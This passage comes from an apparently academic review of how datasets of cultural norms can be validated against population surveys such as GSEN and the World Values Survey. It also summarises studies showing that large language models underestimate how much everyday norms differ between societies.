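Reviewers' votes on an Indian custom come from the few people a dataset maker happened to recruit. To find out what Indians in general think, a researcher has to ask people who had no part in the dataset. Psychologists and economists already run surveys and experiments on norms for their own purposes, so their results are independent of the datasets.

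### Four ways to measure norms

Gelfand and colleagues (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003 to compare "tight" countries, which have strong norms and tolerate little deviance, with "loose" ones. Six questions concerned the country as a whole, such as whether people strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately. Ukraine had the loosest score (1.6) and Pakistan the tightest (12.3). A single score for a country can't be used to test a norm entry, but answers to another part of the questionnaire could be, because people rated how appropriate 12 behaviours, such as eating, singing and arguing, are in each of 15 situations, such as a bus, a library or a job interview. Since people in some countries choose extreme answers more often than people elsewhere, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer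 from that person's ratings.

The Global Study of Everyday Norms (GSEN), reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), is based on this questionnaire. It kept the 12 behaviours and ten of the situations, and added three behaviours (resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone), which made 150 scenarios. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated the scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only a random selection, so the median number of ratings per scenario per society is 54.

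Because the two surveys share questions, they also show how quickly a standard can go out of date. In all 22 societies compared, people rated crying as more acceptable than they had two decades earlier, by an average of 0.56 points. Ratings of flirting fell by 0.34 points. Most other changes were smaller, but a researcher who relied on the older survey could mark a correct entry about crying as wrong.

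The World Values Survey has better samples than either. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) reports that it covers 66 countries and uses stratified random sampling, which divides a population into groups, such as regions, and draws people at random from each. But its questions are further from everyday manners. The 19 used in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) ask whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes are ever justifiable. They could test a dataset entry about divorce but not one about gifts for a host.

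In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber introduced a method in which participants read about a choice, rate how socially appropriate each option is, and earn money when their rating matches another participant's. A student who privately considers a 5% tip generous enough, but knows that most people don't, should therefore rate it as inappropriate. The method measures what people believe the shared norm to be. Because most of the young Saudi men supported women working but thought that other men didn't, it would probably have produced different results from a survey of their own opinions.

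*When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) tested the method against travel guides. The study asked 155 students at an American business school, born in 19 countries, to rate how appropriate tips of 0% to 20% were on a $10 lunch. When students tried to match the ratings of people born in the same country, the tip that foreign-born students rated most appropriate was on average 2.9 percentage points lower than the one US-born students chose. The guides also give lower tips for most other countries than for the United States, but the gap is larger, at nearly 8 points. Their figures average just over 4% for the foreign-born students' countries, compared with 12% for the United States.

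Several things could explain the smaller gap. The foreign-born students lived in the United States and may have picked up American habits. Eleven of the 18 foreign countries had only one student in the sample, who had to match someone from the same region rather than the same country. The guides may also be a poor standard, since one dates from 1988 and another from 2002. US-born students thought their fellow students would consider a tip of about 17% most appropriate, well above the guides' 12%.

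Researchers may get similar answers whichever side of an exchange they ask. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) studied norms for sharing money and found that givers, recipients and uninvolved third parties gave similar ratings. If manners work the same way, Egyptian hosts and guests would rate an empty plate similarly.

| Instrument | What it asks | Who answers | Entries it could test |
|---|---|---|---|
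| Gelfand and colleagues | How appropriate is this behaviour in this situation? | About 200 people in each of 33 nations, half of them students | Everyday public behaviour in 2000–2003 |
| GSEN | The same | 25,422 people in 90 societies, mostly students | Everyday public behaviour in 2023–2024 |
| World Values Survey | Is this act ever justifiable? (among many other questions) | Random samples in 66 countries | Contested moral issues |
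| Krupka and Weber's method | How will others rate this action? | Anyone a researcher recruits | Any entry about approval, but only with a new study |

### Does GSEN deserve the name "gold standard"?

GSEN is the most promising of these instruments for a dataset that covers many countries, because it measures concrete behaviour in 90 societies and its data are public. Its main weakness is that it relies on convenience samples, made up of whoever is easiest to reach. Local researchers recruited people by email, through social media and through survey organisations, and on average 70% of a society's participants were students. Only 61% of all participants passed the attention check, and the rate varied greatly between societies, but the main results were similar when Eriksson and colleagues excluded those who failed.

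To see how much the samples distort the results, researchers can look at questions that GSEN shares with surveys of representative samples. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports three such comparisons:

| Value | Societies | Correlation with representative surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice (abortion, divorce, homosexuality) | 73 | .73 |
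| Equality of men and women | 70 | .74 |
| Belief in God | 74 | .85 |

These are strong correlations for convenience samples. They show that GSEN puts societies in roughly the right order on these values, sharing between 53% and 72% of the variance with the better surveys (the squares of .73 and .85). Its averages could still be wrong, because if students are more relaxed than their elders by the same amount everywhere, every society's average will be too high but the correlation won't change. Values such as belief in God are also very different from everyday norms such as whether people can eat on a bus, and there is no representative survey of everyday norms in so many societies to check GSEN against.

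The same paper compares students' ratings with those of the full sample in 54 societies and finds a correlation of .98. This correlation is inflated because the students are part of the full sample. If they make up 70% of it, and the averages of students and non-students vary equally between societies, the correlation would be about .92 even if the two groups' averages were unrelated. Under the same assumptions, .98 implies a correlation between students and non-students of about .8, which is still high but allows for real differences between the groups.

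GSEN also repeated Gelfand and colleagues' six questions about tightness. Across the 26 societies in both surveys, the two sets of scores correlate at .71. This is decent agreement for different samples taken 20 years apart, since some societies may have changed in that time. With only 26 societies, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .45 to .86. About half of the participants in the older survey were also students, so the comparison would not reveal any bias from sampling students.

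GSEN has almost no country-level data for checking entries about what people commonly do. Some participants rated how common a behaviour is, but there are only 377 such ratings per scenario worldwide, or about four per society. Across the 150 scenarios, global ratings of commonness and appropriateness correlate at .84. That mostly reflects contrasts such as talking at a party, which is common and accepted, and shouting at a funeral, which is neither. It doesn't show that a behaviour is more common in the societies that approve of it more.

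GSEN is therefore a useful reference for how societies differ in their approval of 150 behaviours, especially among younger and more educated people. It is unreliable for checking any single entry. If individual ratings in a society have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average of 54 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.4 points on a five-point range, and some averages come from far fewer people. A few averages are missing because local ethics rules excluded questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and about both kissing and flirting in Kuwait. "Gold standard" is too strong a name for GSEN, but if a dataset ranked societies very differently, the difference would need an explanation.

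### How to check a dataset against GSEN

A dataset maker could adapt the procedure that the same paper used to compare language models with GSEN. It has four steps.

The first step is to match the dataset's entries to survey items. "People in Japan avoid using their phones on buses" matches the item about using a mobile phone on a bus, and "avoid" implies a low rating. "People in Japan are considerate on public transport" doesn't match any particular item. Two people should do the matching separately, before they look at the survey results. Otherwise they could, even unintentionally, keep the matches that make the dataset look good.

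Next, the dataset maker has to convert each label into a graded score. Ideally, several reviewers from each society would rate the entry on GSEN's six-point scale, and the dataset maker would average their ratings. If the dataset has only yes-or-no votes, the share of "acceptable" votes is a rough substitute, although three votes allow only four possible scores.

A single yes-or-no label per society loses much more information. Suppose a dataset maker knows the true average acceptability of eating on a bus in every society, and these averages follow a bell curve, but the published dataset says only "acceptable" or "unacceptable". If half the societies get each label, the correlation between the labels and the averages is about .80. If nine in ten get the same label, it falls to about .58. If all of them do, the correlation is undefined, even though the societies may differ considerably.

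The third step is to calculate a correlation across societies for each item separately. It is tempting to put all the items together, but this gives a flattering result. GSEN's organisers explain why in *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*: ratings vary much more between behaviours within a society than they do between societies for the same behaviour. The following invented figures show the effect:

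| Scenario | Survey, country X | Survey, country Y | Dataset, country X | Dataset, country Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking at a party | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Laughing at a funeral | −1.6 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.6 |

The correlation over all four pairs of figures is .99, because the dataset correctly rates talking at a party as acceptable and laughing at a funeral as unacceptable. But it reverses the difference between X and Y in both situations. A dataset that gave every country the same scores could also do well on the combined test while containing no information about how cultures differ.

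A real check needs many more than two countries. If the true correlation for an item is .60, a sample of 20 societies will typically give an estimate between about .2 and .8, while 90 societies will narrow the range to .45 to .7. Averaging the correlations over many items also helps.

The last step is to correct for sampling noise. Even a perfect dataset would not have a correlation of 1 with the survey, because the survey's averages depend partly on who happened to take part. To estimate how much, researchers split the respondents in each society into two halves, calculate separate averages, and correlate the two sets of averages across societies. Since each half is smaller than the full sample, they then apply the Spearman-Brown formula:

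reliability of the full sample = 2 × correlation between halves ÷ (1 + correlation between halves)

If the halves have a correlation of .68, the full sample's reliability is 1.36 ÷ 1.68 = .81. The square root of the reliability is the highest correlation that a perfect dataset could expect, which here is .90. This is also the average ceiling for GSEN's 150 items, so about a fifth of the measured variation between societies is noise. The reviewers' scores are noisy too, and splitting the reviewers into halves gives their reliability in the same way. The full correction, known as the correction for attenuation, is:

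corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(survey reliability × dataset reliability)

Suppose the observed correlation for an item is .45, the survey's reliability is .81 and the reviewers' is .67. The corrected correlation is .45 ÷ √(.81 × .67), or about .61.

This figure estimates how well the reviewers' scores would match the survey if both groups were very large, but the dataset's actual scores come from only a few reviewers and include their noise. To judge the dataset as it is, a researcher should correct only for noise in the survey, which gives .45 ÷ .90 = .50. Neither correction removes a bias that affects a whole sample, such as the large share of students.

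A correlation also ignores the size of differences. A dataset could rank every society correctly and still exaggerate the gaps between them threefold, as a collection of stereotypes might. Comparing the spread of its scores with that of the survey's averages would reveal the exaggeration.

### Why dataset makers rarely make the comparison

None of the papers on the norm datasets described so far appears to correlate entries with any of these surveys. This is partly because GSEN's results came out in September 2025, after most of the datasets. The older survey was available, but it covers fewer than half as many countries as NormAd-ETI.

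A bigger obstacle for etiquette datasets such as NormAd-ETI is that the surveys cover few of the same topics. GSEN covers where people may eat, but not which hand they should use or whether they should clear the plate, and it has no questions about gifts or shoes. The World Values Survey overlaps even less with etiquette.

Even where topics overlap, the third step needs scores for the same behaviour in many societies. NormAd-ETI has about 35 entries per country, and the instructions for writing them favoured customs that set a country apart. If the entry about leaving food exists for Egypt but not for Canada, the correlation can't include Canada. The labels also don't record how acceptable a behaviour is. Ratings of approval can't test entries that describe what people commonly do, even when the topics match.

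Researchers in the two fields also mean different things by an outside check. Liang and colleagues describe every label in ScopeBench as "externally-anchored", but the anchors are treaties, other benchmarks and the judgments of people from each country. None is a population survey. Borah and colleagues write that the differences they found between countries "loosely" align with the theory of tight and loose cultures. Those differences are in how models treat countries, so even a close alignment wouldn't validate their norms. Correlating the differences with the tightness scores that Gelfand and colleagues published for every nation in their survey would still have shown how loose the alignment was.

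These obstacles are smaller for NormBank and the Iranian dataset, which both pair a behaviour with a setting, as GSEN does, and use three ordered labels. Their makers could look for entries that match GSEN scenarios and compare the labels with average ratings from the United States and Iran respectively. Because each dataset covers one country, they could correlate labels with ratings only across scenarios, not across countries. This is the easier test, because anyone who knows how people behave at funerals and parties will do fairly well on it. A good result would therefore be weak evidence that the Iranian dataset captures what is particular to Iran, though a poor result for either dataset would be a serious warning.

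Makers of etiquette datasets could test their reviewers instead of their entries. Before judging anything about gifts, each reviewer could estimate the average rating that people in their country gave to 30 of the GSEN scenarios. If a reviewer's estimates were far off, their judgments would need a second opinion. Good estimates would be some evidence that a reviewer can judge what other people in the country think, though they would not prove that the reviewer knows about gifts. The test would take each reviewer perhaps half an hour.

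### Norms sorted by Hofstede's dimensions

One project used an established cross-cultural measure. CulturalPersonas, the dataset from *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, contains 60 norms from six countries, which GPT-4o wrote after retrieving passages from academic articles. Two students per country reviewed the norms and then tried to match each one to a dimension from the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored countries from 0 to 100 on traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The students also rated how strongly each matched norm expressed its dimension, as low (0–39), medium (40–59) or high (60–100). They matched over 80% of the norms to a dimension, and the paper reports that all of these showed "correct expressions".

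According to the paper, the students assigned each grade "based on the country's score", so their perfect result on around 50 norms doesn't show that the norms are true. If a student looks up India's score for individualism and copies the matching grade onto a norm about Indian families, the grade will agree with the score even if the norm is false. A perfect result would be remarkable if the students had graded the norms without knowing their country's score, since guessing among three grades would be right only a third of the time.

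Matching a norm to one of Hofstede's dimensions is also a weak test of whether the norm is true. The dataset includes the norm that Indian families often live together in one house, which fits easily under individualism versus collectivism, but so would an invented rule that adult grandchildren must ask permission before changing jobs. The dimensions are broad enough to cover most statements about families, work or authority, and each country has only one score per dimension, so the scores can't distinguish a real family custom from an invented one.

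The project did use an independent survey for another purpose, comparing the personalities that language models expressed with about 217,500 answers to a personality questionnaire from people in the same six countries. Most of the answers came from the United States, and only 98 came from Saudi Arabia. They can show whether a model acting as a Brazilian is as outgoing as Brazilians say they are, but not whether Brazilians follow the norms in the prompt.

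With a few changes, the Hofstede exercise could become a real, though limited, check. Graders would see norms from all six countries in random order, without the country names or scores. They would choose a dimension and a grade for each norm before the researchers compared the grades with the scores. Some of the norms should be invented, to test whether those match the scores less often than real ones. If they matched just as well, the dimensions would be too coarse to validate anything in the dataset.

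## What comparison with survey data has shown

Makers of norm datasets rarely compare their entries with surveys, but psychologists have compared surveys with language models' estimates of norms. These comparisons matter for the datasets because models drafted, filtered or judged many of the entries.

### Everyday norms in the United States

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well models can estimate what Americans consider appropriate. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or reading in church. In a 2023 survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of each scenario. Its estimates explained 89% of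 the variance in the real averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average. It came closer to the averages than any of the 555 participants. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each came closer than at least 98% of participants.

The comparison with individual people is less impressive than it sounds, because participants gave their own ratings rather than trying to guess the average. Each scenario had about 40 ratings and a typical standard error of 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points for individual ratings (0.32 × √40). Someone reporting their own view would therefore typically be about 1.6 points from the average, even if they knew the average exactly. Strimling and colleagues argue that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, but also suggest that future studies give people and models the same task. The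 89% figure doesn't depend on this comparison and is strong evidence that models can tell which behaviour Americans accept.

Strimling and colleagues report that the models also made similar mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from .29 to .60. For example, all four models overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the cinema, and three underestimated how acceptable it is to read in church. Perhaps participants thought of hymn books, while the models' training favoured other kinds of reading. Because models share some errors, a dataset maker who uses one model to check another's drafts will miss some of them.

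### The same task in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), from the same research group, extended the test to 90 societies in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They compared the models' estimates with GSEN, the survey of 150 everyday scenarios. Four models estimated the average rating that people in a named society would give each scenario, on GSEN's scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

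| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the survey's | Correlation across societies, averaged over scenarios | Correlation across scenarios, averaged over societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | .87 |

The last column shows that, as in the American study, the models were good at separating acceptable from unacceptable behaviour within a typical society. The other two columns concern differences between societies. In the models' estimates, societies differed less than half as much as they did in the survey, and the models were poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given scenario. The correlation of .33 means that the estimates share only 11% of their variance with the survey averages.

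Sampling noise in the survey explains little of this. After correcting for it, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found that the models' spread across societies was still only 47–54% of the survey's. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised the correlations to between .26 and .40. The models weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers either, because within a society they spread their ratings of different scenarios, such as a party and a funeral, 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did.

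The researchers tested GPT-5 first and used the results to form two hypotheses, which they registered publicly in April 2026, before they questioned the other three models. They predicted that the models would underestimate the spread between societies and would identify differences better for behaviour people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models. All four models also produced the weak correlations across societies, but the researchers had not registered a prediction about these.

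The project had a fault in storing GPT-5's answers, so the hypotheses were based on incomplete data, in which the spread of GPT-5's answers was 58% of the survey's. Gemini also used extended reasoning on every question, although the registered plan said no model would. Neither problem undermines the two confirmed results, because the tests used only the later models and both hypotheses also held for the two that did no reasoning. However, it would be unwise to rank the models, because their use of reasoning differed.

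### Where the estimates are better

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlations across societies averaged .62 for kissing, .58 for flirting and .42 for swearing, but only .12 for using a mobile phone, .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. Some GSEN respondents had said what a critic of each behaviour would object to. The more often they chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacking sense" for a behaviour, the better the models did on it, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed.

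Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, which would give models more to learn from. They call this explanation provisional because the survey covers only 15 behaviours. If they are right, models may also do fairly well on customs that travel guides often mention, such as leaving food on the plate in Egypt, though GSEN can't test that.

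The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between error and development of −.52 to −.77 across 85 societies. Part of this apparent bias towards rich countries may be statistical. The models exaggerate the differences between scenarios, and people in more developed societies tend to rate scenarios further apart, so the models' ratings fit those societies better whether or not the models have learned more about them. Controlling for this spread and for how unusual each society's norms were removed most or all of the link with development. But development and the spread of ratings are so closely related that the analysis can't fully separate their effects.

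An exploratory analysis by region measured how much of each society's difference from the average society the models reproduced, where 100% would be perfect. The figures were 18–29% for Western societies and 26–44% for Asian ones. The models' good results in Western countries may therefore come mainly from norms that most countries share.

The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed over time. The researchers asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with those between Gelfand's survey and GSEN. Guessing that everything had become more permissive would have given the right direction for 56% of scenarios. Only Gemini did better, at 65%. Models are therefore unreliable for checking whether a norm entry is out of date.

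### Whether better prompts would help

The models might have information about cultural differences that questions in English don't elicit. To test this, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling gave each model 30 of the scenarios in the survey languages of 16 societies. The correlations rose by .04 to .12, and the shortfall in spread shrank by 22% to 69%. But the larger differences weren't always more accurate. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four languages, using each society's own language brought the estimated differences closer to the real ones for only two of the four models, and those gains were no larger than their standard errors.

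Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries' answers, in either English or Arabic. This matters for dataset makers who treat a language as a stand-in for a culture.

Other changes helped little. The estimates remained too similar when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was, and when they used a scale from 0 to 100. Because most GSEN respondents were students, the researchers also asked GPT-5 about university students specifically, which raised its correlation with the students' ratings from .28 to .30.

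A different way of asking might work better. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that models reproduce the range of people's answers better when researchers ask for standard deviations and for the share of people giving each response. That method concerns variation among people, and it isn't known whether it would also widen the gaps between societies in the models' answers. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling say they can't tell whether the models lack knowledge of particular societies, fail to express it in response to their prompts, or convert it badly into numbers.

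They also acknowledge that GSEN's convenience samples are an imperfect standard. Sampling bias could make the models look worse at ranking societies than they are, but only if it varied between countries. The results also may not apply to current models. The researchers used newer models, including GPT-6, to review drafts of the paper but didn't test them on the survey.

### Why both results can hold

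A model can be accurate about each society and still be wrong about how societies differ. The following invented figures show how, with ratings of laughing in two situations in three societies:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party, survey | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Party, model's estimate | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Funeral, survey | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Funeral, model's estimate | −1.5 | −1.6 | −1.7 |

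In every society, the model correctly rates laughing as acceptable at a party and unacceptable at a funeral, and its estimates are never more than half a point off. The correlation between the estimates and the survey ratings is about .97 over all six pairs, but −1 within each scenario. For the party, for example, the survey ratings fall from A to C while the estimates rise. The estimates also differ too little between societies, by 0.1 points between neighbouring societies instead of 0.4.

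The contrast between parties and funerals hides the reversal, as in the earlier example of pooling. If the model had answered 1.6 for every party and −1.6 for every funeral, regardless of society, the pooled correlation would have been slightly higher, at .98. A study of one society, like the American one, has only one column of this table and can't detect the problem.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models' judgments with answers to World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or cheating on taxes are justifiable. It calculated a single correlation for each model, pooling all 1,045 combinations of 55 countries and 19 topics. Claude 3 Opus reached .90 and GPT-4o .89. Much of this agreement could come from learning that people nearly everywhere condemn some of these acts more than others. The models fit Western regions better than the rest,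 with average correlations of .82 and .61, but these figures also pool topics. Researchers could use the existing data to calculate a separate correlation across countries for each topic, which would show how much the models had learned about national differences.

### Errors about moral values

*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral values in 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies and especially poor for the Middle East. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, reports that the models overestimated how much people in countries such as the United States and Canada care about moral principles, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The pattern remained when the researchers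 used local languages. They mainly tested older models, such as GPT-4o, and recruited their main sample online. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail calls the work a warning to researchers who use models as "generators for cultural data".

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini survey questions in many languages without asking it to speak for a country. Its moral views differed less between Western countries and others than people's did, but the differences within each group were not reduced. The effect also varied by topic. The model condemned acts such as tax evasion almost equally in every language, but its answers about political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

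Part of the reduction comes from the design, because the method uses the same answers for all countries that share a survey language and so can't distinguish them, however much their people differ. The results describe what users get when they ask in their own language, and a model may be able to say more about their country than that.

### How the errors could enter a dataset

None of these studies tested a norm dataset, so any conclusion about datasets is an inference, though a reasonable one where a model supplied the content. A model that underestimates cultural differences could write much the same entry about phones on buses for every country. If it is used to filter entries, it could reject a true one because the behaviour seems too unusual. If it judges other models' answers, it could mark good advice as wrong because the advice differs from its own less accurate estimate of the country's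 norms.

How much this happens will depend on the instructions and sources. Asking for norms that set a country apart, as was done for NormAd-ETI and the Iranian dataset, may exaggerate differences instead of shrinking them. NormAd-ETI also took its norms from the Cultural Atlas, so fewer facts had to come from the model. The risk is greater for Multi-Cultural Norm Base, because ChatGPT both wrote the statements and assessed them.

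If the estimates in the invented example were a dataset, it would pass a pooled check with a correlation of .97. It would score 100% on a check with yes-or-no labels, because the survey and the estimates agree that laughing is acceptable at all three parties and unacceptable at all three funerals. A traveller could rely on it to learn not to laugh at a funeral, but it would mislead someone who used it to learn which of the three societies is strictest.

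Editors who work on one country at a time could repair some of these errors by removing a custom that belongs to a neighbouring country, adding one that the model left out, or correcting a statement that is plainly too strong. The editors of the Chinese television norms changed over half of the drafted norms.

Local editors would be less likely to notice that differences between countries are too small or in the wrong direction. An editor from society A would approve an entry saying that laughing at a party is acceptable, and so would an editor from society C. Both would be right about their own country. Finding the mistake requires comparing the two entries, and neither editor has seen the other's. Showing them a number might not help much, because people tend to judge their own society by local standards.

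A project could ask people who have lived in two countries to compare the finished entries for both. They could say where a behaviour is more acceptable without rating either country numerically. This would catch large reversals between the two, but covering every pair among 75 countries would require 2,775 comparisons for each behaviour.

Ratings from three editors per society would be too few to measure the differences between societies. The figures in the GSEN comparison imply that, for a typical scenario, societies' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If individual ratings within a society have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of three editors' ratings has a standard error of 0.87 (1.5 ÷ √3), which is larger than the differences the project is meant to detect. To reach a reliability of .80, the project would need about 25 raters per society, chosen to represent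 more than one kind of resident.
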